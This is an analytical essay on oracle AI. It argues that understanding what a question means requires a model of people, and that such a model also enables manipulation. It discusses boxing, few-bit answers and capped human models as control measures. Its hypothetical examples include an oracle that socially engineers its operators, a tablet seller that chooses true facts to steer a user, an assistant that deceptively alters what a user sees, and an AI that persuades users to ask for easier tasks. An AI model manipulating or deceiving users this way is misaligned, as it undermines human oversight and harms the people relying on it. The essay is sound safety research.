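# Understanding what a question means without modelling the person who asks it: a dilemma for oracle AI

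## What an oracle is, and why its designers wanted it to know little about people

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI whose only intended output is answers to questions. It doesn't trade shares, steer a car or send messages on its own account. Someone asks, it answers, and people decide what to do next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the web forum that hosted much of the early debate. (Computability theory has an older use of the word, for an imaginary device that solves any problem of some class in a single step. That is a different thing.)

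Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two more active kinds of AI. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, as Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of the chapter for a reading group. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. Bostrom also notes that narrow oracles with superhuman ability already exist, such as the pocket calculator. "Answerer" is a broader term for any system that answers questions, whether or not it is a powerful AI.

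An oracle is attractive because people stand between it and the world, and they can check an answer, ask again, or ignore it. Builders can also "box" an oracle by cutting it off from networks and machinery, leaving one channel for questions and answers. Some people treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as the same subject, according to Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. Bostrom counts a reduced need to understand human intentions among the oracle's features, according to one reader's notes on his book. A genie ordered to cure a patient needs to know a great deal about what the patient would refuse, because it is about to act. An oracle only describes a treatment, and a doctor who knows the patient decides what to do with that description.

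So it looked as though an oracle could do its job while knowing little about people. Its designers also wanted this for safety, because a machine that can't predict how people will react to what it tells them is poorly equipped to trick them. But someone still has to work out what the question meant.

### What the words ask and what the person asks

Suppose a traveller asks which way of getting from London to Edinburgh involves the least time sitting on a train. On the literal reading, which is what the words mean regardless of why anyone asked, the correct answer is to walk, because walking involves no time on a train. The intended reading is what the questioner wanted to find out, which here is presumably the fastest rail service. The words alone don't show which reading the traveller intends. A ticket clerk understands the question without having to think about it, because the clerk knows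 that people who mention trains at a ticket office usually want to take one.

Literal answers can be lethal, not just useless like the advice to walk to Edinburgh. In the comments under *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a short post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, one reader imagined a user who demands an accurate answer to how to minimize the number of future human deaths. The oracle replies with a gene sequence to insert into one's DNA. Other commenters worked out that anything that stops people from having children satisfies the request, because people who are never born don't die.

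Another commenter imagined a manufacturer who asks how to make paperclips and receives plans for a machine that would make them without limit. The manufacturer then asks for a way "I'd actually be willing to do" and receives plans for a machine that does the same thing but looks innocuous. The manufacturer tried to repair the question by referring to their own approval, but an answer can win approval just by looking good.

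A human model is any internal representation that lets a system predict what people believe, want, approve or do. The ticket clerk has one, but the paperclip oracle lacks one or doesn't use it. The model of the questioner is the part that concerns the particular person asking. A human model needn't be a separate, labelled component, and it can form without anyone intending it. For example, a system that has learned from its training data that travellers prefer short journeys has a small piece of one.

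Manipulation here means choosing answers for their effect on the questioner's beliefs or acts, in service of an aim the questioner does not share and by means the questioner would reject. The definition is this narrow because every answer affects the person who hears it, and most of those effects are welcome. A doctor who words a diagnosis gently is choosing words for their effect, but isn't manipulating the patient, who shares the aim and wouldn't object to the method. An oracle can manipulate its user without lying. It does so if it mentions only the facts that will lead the user to a particular decision, when that decision serves an aim the user does not share and the user would object to the selection.

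### Why accuracy alone is the wrong target

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main academic paper on oracles, contains both sides of the dilemma. It reviews the available methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

The paper explains why an oracle needs more than accuracy. Asked about an election, a strictly accurate system could reply with a list of atoms. Every entry might be true, and the list might even contain the result, since a particular arrangement of ink and voters amounts to one candidate having won. But no human could work out the result from the list. At the other extreme, a system could never be wrong because it replies "undetermined" to nearly everything.

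The second failure can easily happen. Suppose a system gains one point for a right answer, loses *k* points for a wrong one, and scores zero for "undetermined". If its best answer has a probability *p* of being right by its own estimate, the expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 99 points, the system should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Few forecasts of a contested election reach that level, and the answers to many questions that contain a vague word don't either. Lowering the penalty would make the system answer more often, but it wouldn't solve the problem with the atoms.

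Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask for "informative accuracy", meaning answers that are true and tell a human being something. The second condition involves human concepts, such as "candidate", "win" and "election", and whether an answer is informative depends on what the reader already knows and can follow. A designer who wants to reward informative accuracy has to give the system those concepts or a way to acquire them.

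According to the paper, adding a second AI to interpret between humans and the oracle would not improve security. The interpreter would turn human questions into something precise and the oracle's replies into something readable, so the oracle could stay ignorant of people. But the interpreter would need the model of humans that the designers had kept out of the oracle, and it would write every word the humans read. The humans would then have to trust the interpreter as they would otherwise have had to trust the oracle.

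This seems right if the interpreter has to be about as capable as the oracle, but less clearly right if a weak interpreter would do. The oracle could then be very good at chemistry, say, while knowing nothing about people, and the interpreter would know about people but be too limited to do much with that knowledge. Whether this split can work depends on how hard interpretation is, and interpreting questions in unrestricted English is probably very hard. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls answering natural-language questions on any subject an "AI-complete" problem, meaning roughly that a machine able to solve it could do everything else that general intelligence involves. He adds that whoever could build such an oracle could probably also build an AI that understands human intentions decently, as well as human words. This is in slight tension with the claim that an oracle has less need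 to understand intentions. The two are consistent if "less" means less than a genie, which must get the intention right before it acts, whereas an oracle's user can see a bad answer and rephrase the question.

### Why designers wanted the oracle ignorant

One of the main worries for Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom is social engineering, a security term for getting past a defence by manipulating the people who operate it. Human operators have psychological weaknesses, and a very capable oracle might find them through conversation alone. As methods of control, the paper favours narrow questions, answers only a few bits long, and an oracle that lacks detailed knowledge of people.

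Restricting an oracle to a few bits limits how many different messages it can send. A single yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which allows two messages. Twenty such answers allow 2^20, or about a million, different sequences. A page of English prose carries thousands of bits, and there are more possible pages than anyone could inspect. An oracle that can send only a single "yes" or "no" can't build trust, tell a moving story or slip in a plan with hidden consequences.

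The limit doesn't bound the damage from any single answer, though, since one wrong bit about whether a reactor design is safe is enough to do serious harm. Short answers also make the intended reading matter more. An oracle with a page to fill can say how many hours the fastest train takes and add that walking involves no hours on a train, but an oracle with one bit must pick a reading without showing the user which one it picked.

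Narrow questions help in a different way, since a system for one technical field is less likely to learn about people. Bostrom's later list of variants, in the same reader's notes, includes oracles limited to a domain such as mathematics and oracles that may output only yes or no, or a probability. Denying the oracle information about humanity is the most direct of the three measures. To manipulate its readers, an oracle must predict how they will respond, and without information about them it can only guess.

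The 2012 paper also concedes that questions about society and the economy require the knowledge that the designers would like to withhold. For example, a finance ministry might ask what a higher sales tax would do to employment. Even if the question is perfectly clear, the answer depends on how shoppers and employers behave.

That example separates two reasons an oracle may need knowledge of people: to understand the question and to work out the answer. The concession about economics concerns the answer, while the trouble with the election and the atoms starts with understanding what someone wants to be told. Restricting the oracle to chemistry excludes most of the knowledge needed for answers about people, but the oracle still has to understand what chemists mean. Requiring users to write in an exact formal language removes the ambiguity, but they could still ask about consumer spending,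 which the oracle would need knowledge of people to answer.

Together, the paper's two sets of demands describe an oracle that has human concepts but no detailed knowledge of humans. The demands are compatible in principle, because an oracle could know what "winning an election" means without knowing which argument would sway a tired technician at three in the morning. But the paper gives no reason to expect that a machine that learns about people from data would gain the first kind of knowledge without the second.

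Armstrong put the choice more bluntly in a later post, *Oracle AI: Human beliefs vs human values*. A reply beneath it, apparently his own, divides most attempts to stop an oracle from misleading people into two groups. Some require strict accuracy, in which case the oracle may answer with atom positions. The rest measure how humans react to the answer, which gives the oracle an incentive for social engineering. In the post, Armstrong suggests rewarding the oracle for making people's beliefs about the question more accurate while leaving their values fixed, or very nearly so. He says this might work for a boxed oracle answering a single question, alongside many other constraints, but adds that there is reason to suspect beliefs and values will be hard to tell apart. Even if someone could tell them apart, the oracle would still need an unusually good model of humans to predict what its readers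 will believe after reading the answer and whether their values will have changed.

### "The way the programmers meant them"

Four years before the Oxford paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, considered whether a clever enough machine could work out what its makers meant, as it works out everything else. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he was answering people who proposed an oracle because it seemed not to need any goals. He argued that it does need them, because to produce a good answer it must choose what to find out, how to reason, and which of countless possible outputs to give, and all of that is a search for something. We overlook this because a person who says "half past seven" when asked the time doesn't notice wanting anything.

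If the oracle needs a goal, someone has to specify it, and the natural choice is roughly to have no effect on the world except by answering the programmers' questions in the way they meant them. Yudkowsky takes the "no effect" part first. Suppose a rule assigns infinite negative value to any effect outside the approved channel. A computer moves electrons when it thinks, and a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on everything near it. The displacement may be only the width of a neutron, but chaotic dynamics can turn a tiny disturbance into a large one. Every option the machine has, including sitting idle, therefore breaks the rule and scores minus infinity, so the rule gives it no basis for choosing between them. Whoever proposed the rule meant only effects that matter, but the list of those effects is in people's heads and not in the physics.

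Yudkowsky writes that the last part of the specification, "the way the programmers meant them", isn't a natural category either. A natural category is a grouping that any mind would arrive at by describing the world well. "Electron" is a good candidate. What a programmer meant by a typed sentence is a fact about the programmer, and a machine could describe the keyboard and the voltages perfectly without having any particular reason to pick it out. The gap between the typed words and what the user meant can be enormous. In Yudkowsky's example, a user asks for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. To take this request as intended, an oracle must already have worked out what humans would count as right, which is the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

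Yudkowsky concludes that giving an oracle the right goal is a large and unsolved part of the general problem of making AI safe, not that building one is impossible. The claim about categories needs a qualification that was harder to see in 2008. What people mean may well be a natural category for a machine that studies people, though it isn't one for a machine that studies voltages. A system that has to predict the next sentence in a conversation does better if it tracks what the speakers mean, so it learns "what she meant" as a concept. Large language models learn from human writing in this way, and they easily interpret the traveller's question about Edinburgh as intended. But they can do this because they have learned a great deal about people, which the designers of oracles had hoped to avoid.

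### The argument

The dilemma can now go into numbered steps.

1. A useful answer depends on the intended reading of the question.
2. Working out the intended reading takes a human model.
3. A human model good enough for that is good enough, or nearly good enough, for manipulation.
4. So an oracle cannot be both useful and ignorant of people.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps alone. The third step is why the conclusion matters. If the third step were false, a useful oracle would still know something about people, but that knowledge would be harmless.

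Step 1 is false for some questions. If someone asks for the ten-thousandth prime number, the literal and intended readings are the same, and 104,729 is a useful answer. A commenter in the thread about deadly answers foresaw a limited oracle that could handle only fully specified questions. The objection, from the same thread, is that a person then has to specify the question, and that phrasing a question so that its answer is what you want may be as hard as getting an AI to do what you want. The same problem arises with what the writer Luke Muehlhauser, whose taxonomy LessWrong summarises, calls a predictor, a system that takes a body of data and returns probabilities for future data. A predictor can't misread a question because it never receives one in words, but someone still has to turn the question into data and can make a mistake in doing so.

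Step 2 comes in degrees. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks AIs by how much they grasp of what a user wants or believes, using a request to cure a cancer as its example. The lowest level of system has no understanding of human intentions, so its user might have to veto plans that remove the tumour and kill the patient. The second has a general notion of human health and knows that people care about it, so fewer of its plans need a veto. The third has a model of human beliefs and can warn users when it expects something they don't. The fourth has an explicit psychological model that predicts how users behave and infers their preferences from it. The fifth extrapolates what the user would want with more knowledge, and the sixth extrapolates what they would want if they were as intelligent as the machine.

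The Edinburgh question needs only the second of these levels. The oracle needs a general sense of what travellers care about, but it doesn't need to know anything about this traveller. A question such as "should I take the job?" needs much more. The strength of the human model needed for step 2 depends on which questions the oracle has to answer, and designers have some control over that.

Step 3 has the least support. The argument for it is that both tasks rely on predicting how a person will interpret words. An oracle that picks the explanation its reader will understand best has had to consider how the reader would take the alternatives, including the misleading ones. Arbital's list of risks at the higher levels includes the possibility that accurate psychological models might make it easier to deceive the programmers "if something else goes wrong". *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and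 Garrabrant, 2019) places human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space". These were informed judgements about how close one kind of machine is to another, which nobody had measured.

One objection to step 3 is that understanding a request often takes only coarse facts that hold for nearly everyone, while steering a particular person against their wishes takes finer ones, such as what this person fears, whom they trust, and which mistakes they fail to catch. The words "or nearly" in the premise leave the size of this gap unclear. If it is wide, designers could aim for a machine that knows enough to understand requests but too little to steer a particular person against their wishes. The gap probably narrows as questions get more personal, because a good answer to "should I take the job?" draws on much the same facts that a manipulator would want.

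Different designs test different steps. A pragmatic question-answering model, which infers why someone asked and answers accordingly, tests steps 2 and 3, because it makes explicit how an intended reading is calculated, and researchers can then check how much of that calculation could be used for steering. Limiting how well an AI may model human minds is a bet that step 3 is wrong. A theorem prover that accepts only formal queries tests step 1, because it takes the question exactly as written and the human has to supply a faithful formalisation, meaning a formal query that asks what the person meant to ask. Answerers confined to science and engineering test steps 1 and 2 together. The bet is that many valuable questions require almost no knowledge of people.

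Other designers accept all four steps. They place no limit on what the oracle knows about people and deny only that it will misuse the knowledge. This is consistent with the numbered argument, which concerns only what an oracle is able to do. An oracle that could manipulate its users would still need a reason to. One group of proposals tries to remove that reason by giving the oracle no stake in the effects of its answers, meaning that neither its training nor its objective depends on them. Today's chat assistants also model the people they talk to, and they provide a practical test of step 3, showing whether a system that understands its users well enough to help them can also manipulate them, and whether it does.

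## A model that infers why you asked, and how the same calculation can steer you

A customer asks a barista, "Do you have iced tea?" The café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" would answer the question truthfully, but most baristas would add that there is iced coffee, and hardly any would mention the wine. The barista guesses what the customer wants and adds the information relevant to it. *Why ask?*, a 1979 paper on conversations about practical tasks, already described an appropriate answer in terms of the questioner's goals and the respondent's knowledge.

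Researchers have since turned the guess into an explicit calculation. *Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) presents one for yes-or-no questions, and *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) uses a language model for parts of the calculation so that it can handle ordinary English. The answerer interprets the question without asking the user to choose between readings. Because the calculation's steps are explicit, we can check which of them would also help someone who wanted to steer the customer.

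### From the question to the purpose

The model simulates three speakers. A literal respondent says "yes" or "no" truthfully and ignores everything else. A questioner has a decision to make, such as what to order, and tends to ask the question whose literal answer would help most with it. The barista hears the question, infers which decisions could have prompted it, and picks a reply that helps with the likely ones.

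Working backwards is an application of Bayes' rule. Write *g* for a purpose and *q* for the question:

*P*(*g* | *q*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *g*) × *P*(*g*)

*P*(*g*) is how common the purpose is before anyone asks a question, and *P*(*q* | *g*) is how likely a person with that purpose would be to ask this question. The answerer multiplies the two for every purpose on its list, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Someone who wanted iced coffee would probably have asked for it, so a question about iced tea probably comes from someone who wants iced tea.

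The answerer then scores each possible answer *a*. For each purpose it predicts the reactions *r* that the answer might produce, and it weights their value *V* to the asker by how likely they are:

score(*a*) = sum over *g* of *P*(*g* | *q*) × [sum over *r* of *P*(*r* | *a*, *g*) × *V*(*r*, *a*, *g*)]

The model chooses the answer with the highest score. The same two steps work for instructions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for simulated puzzles in which a person might ask for "the red key" when there are several. The assistant infers the person's goal from their words and movements, then fetches the key they need to reach it.

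The values in the café model came from 453 participants, who rated, from 0 to 100, how happy someone who wanted one thing would be to get another. Linglib, a code library that restates the model formally, lists the averages: 96 for the thing itself, 57 for the closest substitute (iced coffee), 36 for something of the same general kind (soda) and 24 for something unrelated (Chardonnay). In the library's simplified version, the barista assigns a probability of 5/8 to the customer wanting iced tea and 1/8 to each of the other drinks. On a ten-point scale, a bare "no" is worth 3.4 to the customer, mentioning iced coffee 5.56, and listing all three drinks 7.13. The model subtracts a point for each drink mentioned, because talking and listening take effort. That leaves 4.56 for iced coffee alone and 4.13 for the full list, so the barista mentions only the iced coffee.

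The full model's score also includes a term for informativeness, which measures how close the answer brings the customer's beliefs to the barista's. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much usefulness counts relative to informativeness. According to Linglib, fitting the model to human answers gave a weight of 0.96 for questions like the one about iced tea and 0.29 in a different experiment. So even if human answers are the standard, there seems to be no single correct setting for how much an answerer should consider what someone will do rather than just what they believe.

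### How people answer, and what a language model guesses

The human answers came from *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 162 people to type replies to questions like the barista's. About 52% of the replies offered only the closest substitute, 20% offered nothing, 18% offered something similar, and 10% listed everything. Almost none offered only the unrelated item.

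That experiment can't show that purposes matter, since a person who just names the most similar thing would often give the same reply. A second experiment, with 130 people, kept the question and the available items fixed and changed the background story. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins give an example in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*. A friend asks, "Do you have a blanket?", and you have bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. The sleeping bag is the better suggestion if the friend is hosting a sleepover, and the bubble wrap is better if they have to pack a large mirror. Across the 12 pairs of stories, participants' suggestions shifted towards whatever suited the purpose. The literal reading can't explain the shift, since the wording didn't change. This is good evidence for step 2 of the dilemma, at least for everyday questions, because the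 useful answer changed with a fact about the asker.

It is less certain whether people go through anything like the model's steps. In a study in the 2025 paper on language models, 50 participants explained why a reply such as "no, but we have iced coffee" was reasonable. Of the explanations, 43% appealed to the questioner's goals or wishes, 20% to features that mattered for the goal, such as being cold and non-alcoholic, and 21% to general similarity. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this mild support, which seems right because the way people explain a reply may differ from how they would have arrived at it.

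To get beyond a few hand-built scenarios, the same researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, for individual steps of the calculation. They used it to propose purposes, questions and answers, to rate how happy a person would be with each option, and to judge whether an answer was true. The calculation then combined these outputs. Several of these hybrids matched the human answers about as well as the hand-built model did, and better than the language model did when it was given a description of the reasoning and did every step in a single prompt.

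The language model's guesses about the questioner's purpose differed from people's. In another study, 35 participants read each scenario and named three goals the questioner might have. Goals tied to a specific feature of the situation made up 42% of their answers, getting the requested item 35%, and general information 17%. The model's guesses were plausible but stayed closer to the requested item. Its more specific guesses tended to be preferences, such as a dietary restriction, and were less likely than people's to be social reasons, such as getting the item for a friend. This was a qualitative comparison with one small model, and newer models may well do better.

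Leaving a purpose off the list is a more serious error than giving it the wrong prior. If "asking for someone else" isn't on the list, its prior is in effect zero, and Bayes' rule will keep it at zero whatever the person says. Someone asking about a drug for their mother would then get a confident but useless reply, based on a check against their own prescriptions.

### The tablet: an invented example

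Suppose someone asks an answerer whether a certain tablet lowers blood pressure. The answerer considers two purposes, deciding whether to take the tablet and revising for an exam, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). A person who is deciding would ask this question with probability 0.6, and a person revising would ask it with probability 0.2. Multiplying each prior by the probability of asking gives 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so the asker is probably deciding whether to take the tablet.

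The answerer can truthfully say "yes" or "yes, but it is dangerous with your other medicine". A person deciding whether to take the tablet does so with probability 0.9 after the bare "yes" and 0.2 after the warning, and loses 10 by taking it. A student never takes it, but loses 1 by reading the longer answer. The two answerers to compare are a helpful one, which counts the asker's gains and losses, and a seller, who gains 1 for every tablet taken.

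| Answer | Expected value to the asker | Expected value to the seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" | 0.75 × 0.9 × (−10) = −6.75 | 0.75 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.675 |
| "Yes, but it is dangerous with your other medicine" | 0.75 × 0.2 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−1) = −1.75 | 0.75 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.15 |

The helpful answerer gives the warning and the seller gives the bare "yes". Both infer the same purpose and make the same prediction about what the asker would do, and they differ only in their value functions. The seller's answer is true, but it counts as manipulation in the sense defined earlier.

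The helpful answerer uses more of the human model than the seller does. It has to weigh the patient's danger against the student's wasted time, and including the warning is better only if the probability that the asker is deciding exceeds 1/8. The seller can skip that comparison and doesn't need to know which purpose is likelier, because the bare "yes" sells at least as many tablets in either case. This won't be true of every example, since a seller with different pitches for different customers would care a great deal about their purposes. But it suggests that when the most useful thing to say is a warning, leaving it out takes less understanding of the person than knowing to include it.

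### Purposes and weaknesses

The example seems to confirm step 3, that a model of people good enough for understanding is nearly good enough for manipulation. A designer could reply that the answerer's model included more than it needed. It had to cover why people ask about tablets, but perhaps not how they respond to warnings.

A model of purposes covers what people are trying to find out or do, and how much they would value each possible outcome. A model of weaknesses covers the systematic ways people's reactions differ from what would make sense given their own aims and evidence. Tired people miss the qualification in the last line, frightened people overreact to a vivid case, and most people believe a claim more readily after hearing it several times. An answerer could in principle have only the first model and treat every listener as an ideal reasoner.

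Existing models of interpretation come close to this. The model of an assistant that fetches keys treats people as choosing actions that lead to their goals, with some random error, and a single number sets the size of that error. The model contains nothing about fear, flattery or fatigue, yet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that its inferences closely matched those of human raters. The café model represents its questioner in a similar way. So for modest tasks, a machine can work out an intended reading without a theory of how people go wrong, which counts against the strongest form of step 3.

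The restriction would also remove many ways of steering the reader. Burying a warning in the ninth paragraph has no effect on an ideal reader, so an answerer that assumes ideal readers would predict no gain from it.

Assuming an ideal reasoner doesn't remove the seller's method. If an ideal reasoner always takes the tablet after "yes" and never takes it after the warning, the asker's expected values become −7.5 for "yes" and −0.25 for the warning, and the seller's become 0.75 and 0. The best answer for each is the same as before. Choosing which true facts to mention still works on an ideal reasoner because reasoning can't supply a fact that nobody has mentioned.

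### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

Would an ideal reasoner fall for the bare "yes" if she knew that a seller was speaking? Probably not, and one might hope that rational listeners are safe once they know what the speaker wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that this hope is mistaken. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants only to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge updates her beliefs perfectly and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.)

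The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law makes him report the full outcome. Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits all of them. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she knows the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

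The prosecutor didn't lie or exploit any weakness. He only needed to know the judge's starting belief and how sure she has to be to convict, and a model of beliefs and purposes includes both. His method works because the judge acquits by default, so he loses nothing when a result makes her surer of innocence. He can therefore leave her in doubt only when the doubt is just small enough that she still convicts.

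How far the prosecutor can steer the judge depends on her threshold. If she convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, for any *t* above 0.3, the same method gets him convictions in 0.3/*t* of cases. At *t* = 0.5 that is 60%. At *t* = 0.9, which is closer to the usual idea of proof beyond reasonable doubt, it is about 33%, only slightly more than the 30% he would get from an honest investigation. Similarly, an oracle can do little to steer a rational user who wants strong evidence before acting on its answer.

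The harm is also limited. The judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly with or without the prosecutor's investigation. In general, a rational person who knows how her evidence came about does no worse on average for having it. The person in the tablet example had a false belief about the speaker, and so did much worse than if nobody had answered, provided that they would otherwise have left the tablet alone. They believed the speaker was helpful, and a bare "yes" from a helpful speaker would imply that there was no danger worth mentioning, so it was reasonable for them to trust the answer.

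### What the prosecutor has to commit to

The result depends on the strong assumption that the sender of information, here the prosecutor, commits to a way of producing and reporting it before learning the truth, and then sticks to it. *Information Bargaining* (2025) contrasts this with "cheap talk", in which messages are free and bind nobody. If the prosecutor could announce a verdict of his own, he would announce "guilty" every time. The judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone, so he would lose the 60 convictions he gets with commitment.

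Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as in any other communication game between the same parties, so their figure is a maximum. A sender can sometimes reach it under weaker conditions. The prosecutor still gets his 60 if he can hide results but can't forge them, provided the judge knows which investigation he ran. A reputation worth protecting can also partly substitute for commitment, as *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier models. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) examines a judge who suspects that the prosecutor ran follow-up investigations and hid them. If she is uncertain enough about what he can investigate, her suspicion keeps his payoff below the maximum in every equilibrium.

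Suspicion helps a listener in ordinary conversation too. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses the same family of speaker models as the café model, but its speaker wants the listener to adopt one particular belief as well as to have true beliefs. A listener who suspects this discounts what she hears. Weak evidence can even make her doubt the belief more, because a speaker trying to persuade her would have used stronger evidence if he had it. The same reasoning protects the person asking about the tablet. A seller who could truthfully add "and it is safe with your other medicine" would have reason to do so, so leaving it out is close to a warning.

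An oracle's users may have less of this protection, because both the ceiling and the floor apply only to listeners who have the speaker's strategy right. The judge in the theory knows the prosecutor's method, but most users wouldn't know the oracle's, even if it treated every user the same way, as a committed sender would. A judge who mistook the prosecutor for a neutral expert would convict all 100 defendants on his word. Listeners also can't notice a suspicious omission unless they know what the speaker could have said, which is difficult when the speaker knows far more than they do. So an oracle with no model of human weaknesses could still steer people a long way if they were wrong about its aims.

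### Withholding by an assistant that shares your goals

Even if selecting facts is the one method left, forbidding an oracle to hold anything back would sometimes make it worse at helping, for reasons given in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). An assistance game models a person and an AI assistant who receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. In the partially observable version, each may see things that the other doesn't. An action counts as observation interference if it leaves the person with less information than another action with otherwise the same effects.

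When an assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which it doesn't interfere. In one of the paper's examples, the best assistant turns error logging back on so that the person can see whether an installation failed. But people consult an oracle because it knows things they don't, so an oracle nearly always has private information.

In another example, a user asks a computer for the available versions of CUDA, the software that programs need in order to run on Nvidia's graphics chips. There are up to ten versions, some of which won't work with the user's other software. The assistant can see which ones, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible versions, although this leaves the list less complete. If the assistant could write a note that the user would instantly read and understand,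 it wouldn't need to remove anything. Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice even for assistants that can send text, because reading takes time and people misunderstand what they read.

In a less comfortable example, a user chooses between two computers that both suit ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics chips, but it doesn't know which the user prefers. So it makes one of the user's two computers look like a graphics machine and watches which one the user picks. The deception serves the user's long-run interest, but many users would still object to it. The assistant doesn't need to deceive a user who can state the preference directly.

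Human error gives an assistant another reason to withhold information. In one example, a user has to choose between two settings of a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary shows which setting is better, while a long manual page also shows by how much. The user chooses the better setting more reliably when the difference seems larger. Under the paper's formula for such errors, with the error parameter set to 1, the user picks the better setting 98% of the time after reading the summary, when it appears to be worth 4 on average. After reading the manual, the user picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and almost always when it is worth 7. The expected value is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Withholding the detail helps only slightly, and only an assistant that knew how people err would have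 reason to do it, since an ideal reasoner would get 4 either way.

The researchers also simulated a game in which a person chooses among five products and the assistant can blank out the person's view of some of them. When the assistant knew nothing the person didn't, every blanked product lowered the person's result. The more the assistant knew privately, the more blanking helped. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to blank four of the five, which amounts to making the choice for them.

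Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. A user who knows that the list contains only compatible versions learns something from the missing entries. The tablet seller also withholds information, so an auditor who finds only that an oracle left something out can't tell whether it was helping the user or selling to them. The auditor would also have to know why the oracle left it out, and whether the user knew about the practice and would have accepted it.

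### Can a builder leave the weaknesses out?

An answerer that treats its listeners as ideal reasoners can't usefully answer questions about human error, such as why patients skip doses or how a leaflet should word a warning so that people heed it. It also gives slightly worse answers to other questions. In the tablet example, it would predict that nobody takes the tablet after a warning, when one in five still does, and it would have no reason to put the warning first or repeat it. These limitations may be acceptable for an oracle that mostly answers technical questions.

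Keeping the knowledge out is probably harder than giving up its benefits. In the hand-built café model, the answerer's knowledge of people consists of a list of purposes and a table of ratings, and a reader can inspect both. In the 2025 version, the equations still describe a fairly rational customer, but they are filled in by a language model that was trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people who are nothing like that customer. The language model's ratings of how happy people would be with each option correlated with human ratings at 0.92. It was less reliable at judging whether the longer answers were true, and two of the versions that used it for this offered the Chardonnay too often, though less so when it also proposed the questions and answers.

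Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried removing the goal from one of the prompts. The language model had been rating how likely a person with a given goal would be to ask the question, and now it rated this from the situation alone. The predicted answers barely changed, which they say suggests that language models may be able to approximate this kind of reasoning without being told the goal. If so, deleting the explicit model of the questioner from a system like this would not remove its knowledge of people, but would make that knowledge harder to inspect.

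## An AI with a capped model of human minds

Builders could try to limit an AI's knowledge of people from the start instead of deleting it from a finished system. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky describes an AI whose builders have stopped it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name refers to behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who described what people do and avoided talking about what goes on in their heads. Builders could put the same cap on an oracle, which, like a genie, has to work out what someone meant.

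Such an AI could still be extremely good at materials and technology. Yudkowsky thought that might be enough for some achievements that would change the world's prospects, so he counted the design among the few restrictions that could make an AI safer without making it useless. He hoped it would help with several dangers at once. These include the AI manipulating its programmers, which is the danger relevant to the dilemma, and "mindcrime", the mistreatment of simulated people detailed enough to have experiences.

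A cap limits the AI's ability to manipulate its users but doesn't remove its incentive to. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an AI has a reason by default to influence its users if it wants anything that involves them. His *User maximization* (2016) gives an example of how this can happen by accident. Suppose an AI chooses whatever policy makes it most likely that the user's instructions get carried out. If the policy can affect what the instructions are, the AI scores well by getting the user to ask for something easy. An AI that has to design a suspension bridge would score higher if it persuaded the city to ask for a footbridge instead. An AI with a capped model of human minds might have the same incentive but not know what to say to persuade the city.

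### Two ways to build the cap

One kind of behaviorist genie has a clean design and may be able to modify itself. It detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds, and then uses only the approved models. This requires a reliable way to detect every case in which the AI is modelling a human, which for Yudkowsky includes modelling something that humans partly affect. Many things fit that description, such as the level of a river, which depends on rainfall and on when dam operators open the gates. An AI under the cap could record that the gates usually open after two days of heavy rain, but it couldn't reason about an operator who is worried about losing his job.

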